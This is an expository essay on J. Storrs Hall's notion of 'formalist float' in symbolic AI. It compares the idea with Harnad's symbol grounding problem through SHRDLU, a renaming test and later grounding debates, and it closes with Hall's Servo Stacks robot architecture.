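# J. Storrs Hall on "formalist float" and the grounding of symbols in AI

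## What Hall meant by formalist float

Symbolic AI builds artificial intelligence programs from explicit symbols and hand-written rules for manipulating them. A programmer chooses tokens such as CAT, RED or ON, uses them to write down facts, and adds rules for drawing conclusions or making plans. The approach dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s, though accounts differ on when its lead ended. *The Failure of Symbolic AI*, a set of lecture slides from Middlesex University, dates the change to roughly 1990. Kautz (2023), in *Machines Like Us*, puts it as late as 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a contest in recognising objects in images.

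J. Storrs Hall is a computer scientist who worked at Rutgers University until 1997, wrote widely on molecular nanotechnology, and in 2009 became president of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with that technology. His book *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine* came out in May 2007. Simon & Schuster describes it as a layperson's guide that covers the history of AI and its roadblocks before turning to ethics. The ethical part is better known. The book's twentieth chapter, *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, argues that machines may grow more moral than people. "Formalist float" belongs to the historical survey. Peter (2007), in a blog review also titled *Beyond AI*, estimates that the survey takes up about two thirds of the book. He praises it mostly for being easy to read and does not mention the phrase.

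### Where the phrase occurs

In the full table of contents on the bookselling site TextbookRush, "Formalist Float" is the third section of the chapter "Diaspora", after "Computing Power" and "Common LISP" and before "Fuzzy Language", "Symbol Grounding" and "Competence". The previous chapter, "Symbolic AI: The Golden Age", runs from the Turing test to the celebrated programs of the 1970s. Hall therefore places the section on formalist float where his history turns from the successes of symbolic AI to the scattering of the field. The phrase returns near the end of the chapter "Autogeny", Hall's term for how a system builds and extends itself, including its ability to learn. The section there is listed as "Formalist Flat and Autogeny", plainly a misprint.

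Neither passage is openly available, so this account of Hall's meaning rests on these headings, the review and Hall's later writing. Formalist float most likely means the condition of a formal AI system whose symbols are not anchored in perception or action. A formal system operates only on the shapes of its tokens, and "float" suggests that nothing ties them to the world. The nearby section on symbol grounding fits this reading. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad had asked how symbols could have meaning for the system itself and not only for the people who read them. But Hall gave grounding its own section, which suggests that he did not consider the two ideas identical.

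The headings allow a different reading, in which "formalist float" might name a drift among researchers away from working programs and toward logic and theorems. One section is on Common LISP, a standard version of the programming language in which American researchers wrote most of their AI programs. Like the section on computing power, it is presumably about the research community's circumstances. The two readings are compatible, since people who stop testing their formalisms against anything will tend to build systems whose symbols aren't connected to anything, but only the reading about unanchored symbols is a claim about machines.

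Hall's later work gives that reading some support. *The robotics path to AGI using Servo Stacks* (Hall, 2009), which describes a robot design meant to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), contrasts two ways of representing a duck. One is a static data structure "essentially equivalent to a dictionary entry". The other is a working mechanism that can recognise, simulate and even imitate a duck. The paper also mentions, as a familiar argument, that robotics "keeps researchers honest by forcing their systems to cope with the real world". That remark is about the researchers, so the paper does not settle which of the two readings Hall had in mind in 2007.

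Formalist float was only part of Hall's explanation of why symbolic AI stalled. The "Diaspora" chapter opens with computing power, and its other headings point to the looseness of ordinary language and to competence. The headings don't show how much Hall blamed each factor.

### What SHRDLU stored, and what it did

The complaint is easiest to judge on a real program, and SHRDLU is the natural choice. Terry Winograd wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described it in print in 1972. Hall gave it a section in his "Golden Age" chapter, and in 2009 he set his own robot the goal of roughly matching it with physical cameras, manipulators and wooden blocks. He may not have used SHRDLU to illustrate formalist float, so what follows is a reconstruction.

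A user typed English sentences about a tabletop with blocks, pyramids and a box, and SHRDLU moved a simulated arm and printed replies. *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* reprints part of a session that is still impressive. When told to grasp "the pyramid" when there were several, the program replied that it did not know which one the user meant. When told to find a block taller than the one it was holding and "put it into the box", the program worked out what "it" referred to and printed its assumption. It could also report whether any block outside the box was narrower than the one it had picked up earlier.

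When a user tells Winograd's program to pick up a big red block, the block is represented by a set of entries that share an arbitrary name, say B6. In simplified notation, one entry records that B6 is a block, another that its colour is RED, and another that it supports B7, a green cube. Others give its size and position as numbers. B6's redness consists only of the colour entry, which Winograd typed in without any input from a camera.

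The program first analyses the grammar of the command. In a copy of the resulting structure hosted by Seton Hill University, abbreviations mark the clause as imperative and transitive, "a big red block" as an indefinite noun group, and "red" as an adjective. Two other labels, RSS1 and OSS4, point to separate structures for the meaning. The meaning of the noun group amounts to a search for an X that is a block, has the colour RED and is big, and this search returns B6.

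The program then makes picking up B6 a goal and breaks it into smaller goals. The arm must grasp a block to lift it, and it can grasp a block only if the top is clear. B7 is in the way, so the program finds a free patch of table, moves B7 there, and updates the entries for B7's position and support. It moves the arm to a point above B6, records that the arm is grasping B6, raises it, and prints "OK". The user sees the manoeuvre as a line drawing on a screen.

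### The renaming test

We can now replace every internal symbol with a meaningless code, always using the same code for the same symbol. The numbers stay the same, and so do the English spellings in the program's dictionary, but the entry for the typed word "red" now leads to G15 instead of RED.

| Entry, simplified | The same entry after renaming |
|---|---|
| (IS B6 BLOCK) | (G11 G12 G13) |
| (COLOR B6 RED) | (G14 G12 G15) |
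| (SUPPORT B6 B7) | (G16 G12 G17) |
| (GRASP B6) | (G18 G12) |

The program runs exactly as before. A user who types the command sees the arm set the green cube aside and lift the red block, because every step depended only on whether one token matched another and on arithmetic with the coordinates. But a programmer who reads the listing can no longer tell what the program is about, and could just as well take it to be about containers and a dockside crane. Some of Winograd's original names, such as B6 and OSS4, were already codes, and he took the name SHRDLU from the order of the keys on a Linotype machine.

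Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, had recommended much the same exercise in his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". He complained of "wishful mnemonics", names for parts of a program that claim what the programmer still has to show. Someone who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has begged the question. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead, then seeing whether anybody could still be persuaded that it implemented some part of understanding. There is no sign in the contents list that Hall drew on McDermott. The temptation to use such words was real. Nilsson (2010), in his history of the field, discusses SHRDLU in a section headed "Understanding".

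McDermott's point was about evidence. A suggestive name makes a program look cleverer than anyone has demonstrated, so he proposed removing the name and looking again. Renaming a program G0034 does not show that it understands nothing, and the same is true of SHRDLU, because any program would run unchanged under new names, including the control software of a robot with cameras and hands.

The difference shows up after the renaming. Suppose the robot's token G15 switches on whenever the camera picks up reddish light. A stranger could then discover its referent, the thing in the world that the symbol stands for, by holding up coloured cards one at a time. This wouldn't work with SHRDLU. The stranger would have to notice that G15 goes with the typed word "red" and would need to know English to get any further. The renaming reveals formalist float, which, as reconstructed here, is the lack of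 any connection on the machine's side between the token and red things.

### The defence of SHRDLU's symbols

SHRDLU's symbols governed what the arm did. If the entries for B6 and B7 had been different, the arm would have gone elsewhere or left the green cube alone. Some tokens affected its movements more than others. The program used position and size in every plan but used colour only to pick out objects, so Winograd could have swapped RED and GREEN in all the entries and in the dictionary without changing any movement. Still, the symbols had things to refer to within the simulated world, and the program acted on those things successfully.

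The obvious reply is that the simulated world is itself made of symbols. The block B6 is nearly the same thing as its bundle of entries, so the link from "red block" to its referent stays inside the machine. Rapaport (2017), however, argues in *Semantics as Syntax* that a system can get meaning from relations among its own symbols, provided it has both words and internal stand-ins for what the words are about. On this view, people are in the same position, since a brain deals only with its own representations of blocks. SHRDLU fits Rapaport's description fairly well because it has parsed English, block entries, and procedures that connect them.

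Even on Rapaport's terms, SHRDLU has no way for its stand-ins to turn out wrong. When the simulated arm closes on B6, the program records that it is grasping B6, and the record is true because nothing else could make it false. If a real arm dropped a wooden block, the program would still list the block as held, and no part of it would check that record against the table. This seems a better statement of the complaint than saying only that the symbols are meaningless, because it specifies what would go wrong and when.

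One can also grant that the symbols float and defend this as an advantage. Formal systems are useful because they abstract from their subject. Seven plus five makes twelve whether one is counting sheep or dollars, and a valid proof remains valid when someone changes the words. A planner that works equally well for toy blocks and shipping containers is more useful than one that works only for blocks. The mathematician David Hilbert reportedly remarked that in geometry one must be able to speak of tables, chairs and beer mugs in place of points, lines and planes. This is the renaming test, presented as a virtue. Mathematicians associate the word "formalist" with Hilbert's school, but it is unclear whether Hall intended the allusion.

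This is a sound defence of logic, or of planning software. But somebody has to check that the rules fit the containers, that a container does support what stands on it and that the crane can reach. A geometer does this for geometry, and Winograd did it for SHRDLU. Floating symbols are harmless as long as a competent person is there to connect them to the things they stand for, but they become a handicap when the machine is supposed to manage alone, as researchers in symbolic AI wanted it to.

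### Who makes the next symbol?

Winograd himself later became a critic. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that a program of this kind is limited to the objects, properties and relations its programmer has specified in advance. Hall made a similar complaint about Copycat, Melanie Mitchell's program for solving analogies between strings of letters, in *Analogical Quadrature*, an unsigned Foresight Institute post in a series by him. He wrote that Copycat's operations and its ontology, the set of categories it works with, are "all idiosyncratic and hand-coded", and that there is no clear way to build a learning machine that extends them automatically. He called these essentially the problems of any symbolic AI.

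Others had noticed how much work hand-coding took. The University of Southampton's *Immediate future of AI*, a course posting from 2001, says that researchers could make AI's toy models grow only by adding more and more symbolic knowledge, often customised for the problem. Hall's objection would hold even with unlimited labour, because people, rather than the machine, would still be extending the model.

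SHRDLU, a program of this kind, could learn a new word by combining categories it already had. In Winograd's published session, the user defines a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program then builds one on request. But no sequence of such definitions would have produced "wet" or "fragile", because Winograd had not provided the categories needed to define them and would have had to add those categories himself.

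Hall uses the phrase again in the "Autogeny" chapter, which suggests that he saw a connection between floating symbols and the inability to grow. A plausible link is that if the meaning of RED exists only in the programmer's mind, only the programmer can add another colour. But a system can have either fault without the other. A factory camera that sorts parts into ten fixed classes has symbols firmly anchored in perception, yet it cannot add an eleventh. AM, Douglas Lenat's 1976 program, which Hall also discusses in his "Golden Age" chapter, formed new concepts without perceiving anything. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts from set theory and derived others by rule, including the prime numbers. Its discoveries eventually dried up, and Lenat and John Seely Brown later attributed much of its success to a lucky fit between elementary mathematics and the language LISP. Even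 so, AM was a formal system that extended itself a little, and anyone who argues that growth requires anchoring has to account for it.

Hall did not think that hand-coding made a program worthless. In Foresight Institute's *AI*, a companion post that refers to terminology from *Beyond AI*, he grants that a machine with pre-programmed skills and ontologies would have a built-in "glass ceiling" on the kinds of thing it could learn, and adds "but then so do quite a few people". He thought that all the techniques of the time, combined on a rack of servers, would already produce the equivalent of a dull but functional human, and that the main obstacles were the project's size and poor economics. In the post on analogy, he guessed that the eventual solution would keep symbolic methods but combine them with numerical ones, and that the machine would have to search for new symbolic operations itself.

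## Harnad's symbol grounding problem and Hall's complaint compared

Stevan Harnad, then a psychologist at Princeton, wrote *The Symbol Grounding Problem* to criticize a theory of the human mind defended by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. According to that theory, thinking consists of manipulating symbols, so a computer running the right program would think as people do. Harnad objected that the theory leaves out whatever gives symbols their meaning. He discussed AI programs mainly as evidence.

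### What counts as a symbol system

Harnad lists eight conditions for a symbol system, because people use the word "symbol" loosely. The system has arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer. Explicit rules, which are also made of tokens, combine and recombine these tokens using only the tokens' shapes. Some tokens are atomic and others are strings of atoms. The whole system must also have a consistent interpretation, in which tokens might stand for objects and strings for states of affairs.

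A thermostat fails Harnad's test for a symbol system because it contains no rule that one can take apart and recombine with others, even though its behavior fits the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees". Harnad also excludes neural networks, since their patterns of connections don't break down into parts with a grammar.

Johnston and Williams point out in *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem* that the first seven conditions fit any general-purpose programming language. A neural network running on an ordinary computer can meet these seven, but it does not meet the eighth, because nobody can normally assign a real-world meaning to each of its internal units. So the problem arises only for programs that people can read. This readability made symbolic AI attractive to programmers, but it also made it easy for them to credit the machine with their own understanding.

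### The learner with only a dictionary

Suppose someone who speaks no Chinese has to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each time the learner looks up an unfamiliar string of characters, the entry contains only more characters. Harnad calls this a merry-go-round. Every word in a definition has its own entry, so the learner always has another word to look up, and because the number of entries is finite, the search must eventually return to one already visited.

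Harnad thought this version was difficult but possible. Cryptologists have done something similar with ancient scripts, but they could draw on a first language and their knowledge of how people live. In the version he thought impossible, the learner has no first language, which is closer to the position of a purely symbolic program. Harnad adds in a note that the task would be just as hopeless with the whole of Chinese literature to hand, a claim that is now debated because of language models.

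The learner would need outside help with only a small share of the words. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues treated dictionaries as networks in which defining words point to the words they define. They calculated that someone who already knew roughly one per cent of the words could learn the rest from definitions.

Harnad's argument draws heavily on John Searle's Chinese room (1980). Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined producing faultless Chinese replies by following a program's rules for matching shapes. He argued that since he would understand none of the Chinese, neither would a computer running the same program. Harnad concludes that the meaning of the computer's symbols is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", like the meaning of print in a book.

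Harnad thought that programmers had been running into the symbol grounding problem for years under the name of the frame problem, the problem of specifying what changes and what stays the same. A program may describe a scene and answer questions about it sensibly, yet not "know" that a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. A programmer can always add a rule about telephones, but Harnad compared each addition to a few more turns through the dictionary.

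That diagnosis is open to doubt. A robot that has left the room can't see the telephone either, so it also needs a general expectation that objects persist. A camera alone won't provide that expectation, but it lets the robot discover when the expectation is wrong.

### From horses and stripes to zebras

Defenders of the symbolic theory usually answered that symbols get their meaning once someone connects the program to the world "in the right way". Harnad replied that finding the right way is almost the whole problem of cognition. A camera, for example, supplies only patterns of light, and the system still has to recognize which patterns are horses. His own proposal starts with sensory input and builds up to symbols.

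It begins with iconic representations, which are internal analogues of sensory input. The icon of a horse, for example, preserves the shape the horse casts on the retina. By laying one icon over another and measuring the mismatch, a system can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are without knowing what a horse is.

To identify something as a horse, the system needs more than icons, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. It has to reduce them to the features that reliably distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. A detector for these features outputs a categorical representation. Some detectors may be innate, but evolution could hardly have anticipated every category, so the system must learn most of them. Harnad suggested doing this with a neural network that receives icons with feedback about their names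 and adjusts its connections until it stops making mistakes.

Many philosophers and psychologists doubted that the required features exist. Wittgenstein had argued that games have no single feature in common, and the same might be true of views of horses. Harnad answered that nobody had looked properly and that the learning methods were new. Neural networks have since supported his position, because they reliably recognise horses in photographs. The images must therefore contain something that distinguishes horses, even if nobody can write it down as a short list.

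Symbols come last. Up to this stage "horse" is only a response that the system gives when a horse appears, and a collection of such names is what Harnad calls "an inert taxonomy". The names begin to work as symbols when the system can combine them into statements about what belongs to what. If it can recognise horses and can recognise stripes, it can learn a new word from a description:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

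It could then identify its first zebra without ever having seen one, because "zebra" inherits its grounding from the two detectors. The Chinese dictionary also defines "zebra" as "striped horse", but the learner on the merry-go-round gets nothing from that definition without a way to recognise horses.

"Horse" need not be one of the elementary symbols. Harnad claims only that some set of symbols must be grounded directly, and he treats the detectors as provisional. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Saul Kripke, people might first apply the word "gold" to a shiny yellow metal, then discover fool's gold and have to look for better features. But the formula for "zebra" also contains "&", and he says in a note that the system needs "not", "all" and other logical words. No detector picks out instances of "not". These words presumably get their meaning from the rules for using them,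 in which case a few symbols have meaning without sensory grounding.

### Two complaints that are easy to confuse

Harnad's paper supports two complaints about a program such as SHRDLU:

(a) The designer supplies the meaning. RED is about red things only because Winograd and his users take it that way.

(b) The system has no causal link to the world through perception and action. Nothing red ever affects the token RED.

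Both complaints apply to SHRDLU, which is probably why they look like a single complaint. Only (a) applies to an industrial robot. Johnston and Williams mention such robots for a different purpose, as systems in which every variable can have one fixed meaning, such as the position of a joint, the reading of a distance sensor, or the x-coordinate of a widget the robot has recognised. An engineer chose the category "widget" and wrote the test for membership. Yet when a real widget shifts on the belt, the recorded x-coordinate changes and the arm goes to a different place.

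A hypothetical program illustrates the reverse case. It receives copies of thousands of clay tablets in a script nobody can read, groups the signs by their neighbours, and finds a class of signs that nearly always come before numerals. No designer chose this class or could say what it stands for. The program has no camera or arm, so (b) applies to it in full, at least if the link must run through its own senses.

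Someone could object that the program's symbols have no meaning, so it hardly counts in the program's favour that the designer didn't supply any. The objection is fair, and it exposes an ambiguity in (a) where Harnad and Hall diverge. Point (a) could concern either who chose the categories or for whom the symbols mean something. The tablet program chose its own categories, but its symbols may still mean nothing to anyone.

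### Which complaint each man presses

Harnad defines his problem by (a), asking for whom the symbols have meaning, and uses complaint (b) to explain it. In a purely symbolic model, he writes, "the crucial connection between the symbols and their referents is missing", and the detectors are meant to restore it. He proposes testing whether the resulting system meets the eight conditions and can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. In his view, passing would make the meanings intrinsic to the system, though he concedes that it would not guarantee subjective meaning.

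By "formalist float," Hall probably means complaint (b). His later criticism of Copycat is a form of (a), but it concerns who chooses the categories, so it would stand even if Copycat understood every letter it handled.

Harnad and Hall also had different purposes. Harnad writes in a note that grounding is strictly a problem for modelling the mind, not for AI in general. He argues that if a program such as an automated dictionary does all that its builders want, they have no reason to demand intrinsic meaning, although he suspected that grounding would improve performance in robotics and machine vision. Hall was mainly concerned with performance, because he was writing about why AI had stalled. Harnad also set motor skills aside, assuming that his account of the senses would also apply to them. Hall gave action as much weight as the senses, as his duck mechanism shows.

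Still, Harnad and Hall both disliked symbolic AI's reliance on ever more special-purpose rules, and both expected a hybrid of symbolic and non-symbolic methods. Harnad wrote of "a free-floating symbolic level" that no route from the senses would ever reach, which is very close to Hall's image. Hall may have had the passage in mind when he chose the word "float", but the metaphor is an obvious one. It is unclear whether his section on symbol grounding cites Harnad. By 2007 the term "symbol grounding" was common in AI, so he could have used it without a citation.

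### How much of a language has to touch the world?

The case against demanding too much grounding is older than Harnad's paper. Aaron Sloman's *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985) began from the same threat of an endless regress, in which a machine translates each symbol into another. Sloman argued that even a plain computer attaches simple meanings to some symbols without help from a reader. An address in a program makes the machine do something to a particular location in its memory, and that causal relation is enough for the address to refer to the location.

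Sloman used theories to explain how symbols can refer to the outside world. The axioms of Euclidean geometry partly define "point" and "line" by limiting what the words could stand for. A person blind from birth can attach nearly the same meanings to colour words as a sighted person, since much of the meaning lies in links to ideas such as surface, edge and pattern. Sloman also compared two programs that differ only in that one has cameras and mechanical arms and the other has just a text terminal. He argued that the second can still think about the same world, as a blind and paralysed person can, or as paleontologists can think about animals they never met. A symbol system may make contact with reality "only at relatively scattered points".

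Much of this is compatible with Harnad's scheme, in which most words get their meaning from other words, but the accounts differ on how words do this. "Zebra" can be explicitly defined by joining symbols the learner already has with "&". Sloman points out, however, that nobody can define Einstein's concept of mass in Newton's terms, so physicists must have acquired it by learning a theory in which it plays a part. In later work Sloman attacked the grounding idea by name and recommended "symbol tethering" instead, where a few ties hold a whole theory in place.

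Harnad's best answer is that the learner of a theory never starts from nothing. The physicist can already read a dial, and the blind person knows surfaces and edges by touch. Even the program with only a terminal has more to start with than it appears to, since Sloman requires its internal procedures to be rich enough to support seeing and acting. If someone plugged in a camera and restored the code for operating it, the program could use the pictures, whereas SHRDLU could not. Sloman himself insists on some causal link to the world, through the senses or through other agents, because a thinker without one could think about a possible world resembling ours but not about the Tower of London.

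William Rapaport concedes less. He says that semantics is nothing but syntax, using "syntax" in the philosopher Charles Morris's wide sense to mean the relations of signs to one another, leaving out objects and interpreters. The relations between a system's words and its internal representations of things are syntax in this sense. Rapaport (1985) had argued, in reply to Searle, that attaching meanings to symbols would itself take the form of an algorithm, which a computer can run.

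Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to theories of this type, arguing that if each symbol's meaning depends on all the others, two people with slightly different beliefs can never understand each other. Rapaport answers in *What Did You Mean by That?* that speakers can negotiate meanings when they notice a misunderstanding. That seems an adequate answer for people who share a room and can point at things. The renaming test raises a more serious difficulty. If SHRDLU's symbols fit a dockside crane equally well, the relations among them limit what they could be about but don't determine it.

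Rapaport's comparison with the brain does not help much here, because a person's representation of a block changes when somebody moves the block, whether or not the person expected it. His theory is a serious account of how symbols could mean something without an outside reader, and it is probably right about "and" and "not", but it does not resolve complaint (b).

### Robots that invent words, and the designer's share

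Luc Steels, who founded AI laboratories in Brussels and Paris, thought that experiments had settled the debate, and he titled a 2008 paper "The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved. So What's Next?" In his Talking Heads experiment, software agents looked through movable cameras at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. One agent picked a shape, found a feature that set it apart from the rest, and produced a word for that feature, inventing one if it had none. A second agent guessed which shape the first one meant. Both then strengthened or weakened their links between words and features depending on whether the guess was right. Over many rounds, the agents converged on a shared vocabulary that no programmer had written.

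Steels's agents answer both complaints to a considerable degree. The coloured shapes affect what the agents say, and the agents invented the words and many of the distinctions behind them. But the experimenters wrote the rules of the game and chose the whiteboard and the measurements, such as colour and position, from which the agents could build distinctions. Harnad's test requires a system to connect its symbols to everything they refer to, on the scale of a human life. Some philosophers had doubted that a machine could ground symbols of its own making, and Steels showed that it can, though only in a very small world.

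In "Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem" (2005), a review of fifteen years of proposals, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi set out the "zero semantical commitment condition." Under this condition, a system may use sensors, motors and its own computing resources, but nobody may install meanings in it beforehand or supply them from outside. They found that every proposal they examined broke the condition, including Harnad's. His network learns to detect horses from feedback about their names, given by someone who already knows what a horse is.

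Taddeo and Floridi are right that designers tend to build their own knowledge into a machine and then overlook it. But their condition seems too strict as a requirement for meaning, because children would fail it. Infants are born disposed to notice some things and not others, and adults point at animals and say "horse". If the child's word still has a meaning for the child, then such help cannot disqualify a machine. Feedback also doesn't have to come from a teacher. An animal that eats the wrong mushroom is corrected by the effects of eating it, and in 2001 Angelo Cangelosi and Harnad published simulations in which artificial foragers learned to sort mushrooms by trial and error. Taddeo and Floridi could answer that the programmers still decided which mushrooms were good to eat.

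Hall's standard allows a teacher to say "horse", as long as the machine can also find categories its builders had not thought of.

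## The robot architecture Hall proposed instead

Hall devotes two chapters of *Beyond AI*, "Analogy and Perception" and "Design for a Brain", to his own design for a machine that could form new categories. Their section headings, listed by TextbookRush, give an outline. "Analogy and Perception" moves from Copycat to case-based reasoning, in which a program handles a problem by recalling a similar one. It then covers associative processing, the subject of Hall's doctoral thesis, in which a computer compares an input with everything in its memory at once. "Design for a Brain" ends with sections called "Servo with a Simile", "Analogical Quadrature" and "Autogeny". A servo is a controller that compares a measured value with a target and acts to reduce the difference, as cruise control does with a car's speed. A servo with a simile is presumably one that handles a new situation by likening it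 to an old one.

Hall's 2009 robotics paper gives the fullest openly available account of such a design, an architecture called Servo Stacks. Its servos have memories and its core extends itself, so Hall probably developed it from the book's proposal, though he may have changed the details.

### Servos on top of servos

Hall starts from the idea that brains evolved to control bodies, and that evolution usually meets a new demand by copying a working structure and changing it slightly. The neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, looks surprisingly uniform across regions. Hall infers that higher thought runs on body controllers "pressed into service as brain controllers". He also cites some evidence that the brain structures for grammar grew out of, or overlap with, those for fine sequences of hand movements.

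Hall proposes a stack of servos, each of which takes its target from the level above and its feedback from the level below. The lowest servos deal with pressure on the skin and the strength of muscle contractions. Above them come joint angles, then footsteps, then getting from room to room, then serving coffee, and finally entertaining guests. Many AI designs instead pass information along a chain from the senses to interpretation, thought, planning and then the muscles.

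Symbolic AI had mostly begun with high-level reasoning. In Foresight Institute's *Is Robo Habilis a gateway to Intelligence?*, Hall recalls that even Shakey, an early mobile robot, used separate programs, written in different programming languages, to control its body and to reason. He compares the field's early work to a company with a board of directors and secretaries but no factories or sales force.

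This argument shows how thought might have arisen from control but, as Hall agreed, engineers could build the machinery another way. He thought that using a body was probably the easiest way, and that real robots would expose researchers' blind spots fastest.

### How a sigma chooses an output

Hall calls his basic unit a sigma, short for situation, goal, memory and action. A sigma looks up remembered cases and uses the output from the one that fits best, whereas an ordinary servo calculates its output from a formula an engineer has chosen.

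Take an invented example, in which a sigma controls the throttle of an engine and remembers three cases:

| Starting speed | Speed reached | Throttle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.3 | +200 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.6 | +500 |
| 1,400 | 1,500 | 0.2 | +100 |

The engine is running at 1,050 and the target is 1,480. The case that went from 1,000 to 1,500 is by far the closest of the three, off by 50 at the start and 20 at the end, so the sigma sets the throttle to 0.6. It could also interpolate. The engine needs a change of +430, which lies between +200 and +500, and a straight line between those two cases gives a throttle of 0.53.

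Hall writes each record as (s, p, d, f), where s is the target, p the output, d the change and f the feedback at the start. If we take the speed reached as the target, the best case above becomes (1500, 0.6, +500, 1000). Storing the change lets the sigma use the case at other speeds. Suppose the engine is at 2,000 and the target is 2,500. By comparing changes, the sigma finds the +500 case and opens the throttle to 0.6. If it compared only absolute speeds, it would pick the case with the nearest numbers, which went from 1,400 to 1,500, and open the throttle to only 0.2.

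A real engine might need more than 0.6, because holding a high speed takes more fuel than holding a low one. The record therefore includes the starting speed too, and Hall gives every signal a strength as well as a value. A signal at zero strength has no effect on the sigma, and one at partial strength only decides between cases that fit about equally well.

The same records serve four purposes, depending on which values the sigma receives and which it has to fill in:

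- **Control.** It receives the target and the current speed, and supplies the throttle setting.
- **Sequence.** It receives a target and steps through the remembered changes that lead there.
- **Simulate.** It adds the remembered change to the current speed and treats the sum as the next reading, so it can run through a series of steps while the real engine idles.
- **Recognise.** It receives the speed and the rate of change, and fills in the rest. An engine at 1,000 that is gaining 500 is probably on its way to 1,500 with the throttle at 0.6.

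Hall's paper gives the same wiring for the sequence and simulate modes, probably by mistake. In sequence mode, unlike in simulate mode, the steps likely go on to drive something.

Hall explains the principle more simply in Foresight Institute's *Associative memories*, where each memory consists of a situation, an action and a result. Searching by situation and action gives a prediction, and searching by situation and desired result gives a plan. Comparing the present with every memory takes a lot of computation. Hall supposed that one comparison might take a million operations, in which case a workstation of the time could check about 1,000 concepts in a tenth of a second. He expected that by 2020 a graphics processor could check ten million in the same time, which he put in the human range. He blamed the failure of earlier case-based reasoning partly on the lack of this much computing power.

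The sigma also owes something to symbolic AI. Hall repeats a story that John McCarthy, the inventor of LISP, called the General Problem Solver "a symbolic servo". That program, an early one by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, chose operations that reduced the difference between the present state and the goal.

### Imitation by arithmetic

Reusing a change at a new speed is a simple case of what Hall calls analogical quadrature, which means finding D such that A is to B as C is to D. When a system can represent its concepts as points in a space, the Foresight Institute post on the subject reduces the problem to ordinary vector algebra:

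D = C + B − A

Suppose a person slides a block across a table from A = (1, 2) to B = (3, 2), and the robot has its own block at C = (1, 5). The difference B − A is the movement, two units to the right. Adding it to C gives the new position for the robot's block, D = (1, 5) + (3, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, 5). A robot that replayed exactly what it saw would reach for (1, 2), where it has no block. Quadrature makes imitation possible by letting the robot do what fits its own situation in the way the person's action fitted theirs.

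*Self-Programming through Imitation* (Hall, 2011) shows how much a robot must work out before it can do this sum. A person puts one block on another and the robot tries to do the same. It sees the scene from a different angle, and it has to decide whether to use its right hand just because the person did. Suppose the person stacked a small green block on a large red one, and the robot has only a large green block and a small red one. If size matters, the robot should put red on green. If colour matters, it should put green on red. The formula can yield either answer, depending on what the coordinates stand for. If the person then says "Now do this with those", puts his hands in his pockets and whistles, the robot must also work out that the whistling is not part of the task.

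Hall proposed letting the robot describe a block in several ways and choose a description that suits the situation, much as a listener settles the meaning of an ambiguous sentence. The robot would divide the observed action into levels. It could keep the upper ones (reach, grasp, lift, place, release) almost unchanged, use quadrature in the middle, and find the right grip by trial and error. If quadrature failed, it would search its other memories for a better match. Hall doesn't say how the robot would settle on size or colour, except that context would favour one interpretation, as in Copycat. Perhaps the robot would learn to put small blocks on large ones after a few of its towers fell.

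In the Foresight Institute's *AI summing up*, Hall set a harder task for a machine, which was to watch a lot of sweeping and then sweep a room it had never seen, without any preprogrammed knowledge of sweeping. He guessed that a machine of the time could copy the strokes of someone sweeping a room, but would fail if the furniture moved.

### What a concept is made of

Sigmas pass each other signals, and in Hall's experiments each signal was a list of 1,024 numbers. One list can carry several messages at once. The sender gives each message its own randomly chosen pattern of the same length, multiplies the pattern by the value it wants to send, and adds the results. Two random patterns of that length are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a receiver that checks for one pattern picks up very little from another. Designers can connect any sigma to any other without keeping a central register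 of codes, because the receiver ignores messages it has no records for.

Hall's claim that a signal can carry an arbitrary number of messages is too strong. The typical overlap between two random patterns of 1,024 numbers is about 1/32, or three per cent. With a hundred other messages of equal strength in the same signal, the interference grows to roughly 30 per cent of the message the receiver wants.

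Any two connected sigmas share an interpretation of the numbers that pass between them, but the system as a whole has no common code. The connections can also change, at least at the higher levels. An active subnet configuration is a recorded pattern of active, connected sigmas, including which ones drive which others and how strongly. It serves as a concept, and the system can restore it later, name it and pass it from one sigma to another. From the configurations for "pick up the red block", "red block" and "blue ball", a higher sigma can assemble one for "pick up the blue ball". Hall notes that this lets the system build complex thoughts out of simple ones, as symbolic programs do. The sigmas that assemble configurations are no different in principle from those that move an arm, so the robot would have to learn and practise thinking as well as movement.

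In this scheme, the concept of a duck is the configuration that connects all the sigmas with duck-related memories, such as a waddle or a quack. In recognise mode, these sigmas take in sights and sounds and signal that a duck is present. In simulate mode, they run through what a duck would probably do next. When they drive the robot's motors, the robot imitates a duck. Hall's planned robot had no legs, so it would have had to imitate the quack rather than the waddle.

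### Why this would stop symbols from floating

Hall connected body control with symbol grounding, though without naming formalist float. In *Robo Habilis*, an October 2009 post for the Foresight Institute, he suggested that one path to human-level AI might follow the one evolution took. A reader, Tim Tyler, objected that building robot controllers was a separate problem, and that games and puzzles were purer tests of intelligence. Hall replied in a second Foresight post that classic AI had already tried games and puzzles. Its programs did well at puzzles and freshman calculus, but could not recognise a dog in a picture, as any toddler can.

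But he also rejected the simplest argument for bodies, that SHRDLU doesn't really know what a red block is but a robot that plays with one does. A body, he wrote, performs no "magical transubstantiation of meaning into symbols". A blind paraplegic still has meaning in his mind, because his brain retains the machinery for the control he has lost. Meaning depends on this machinery, which lets a mind imagine, predict and describe things and relate other concepts to them.

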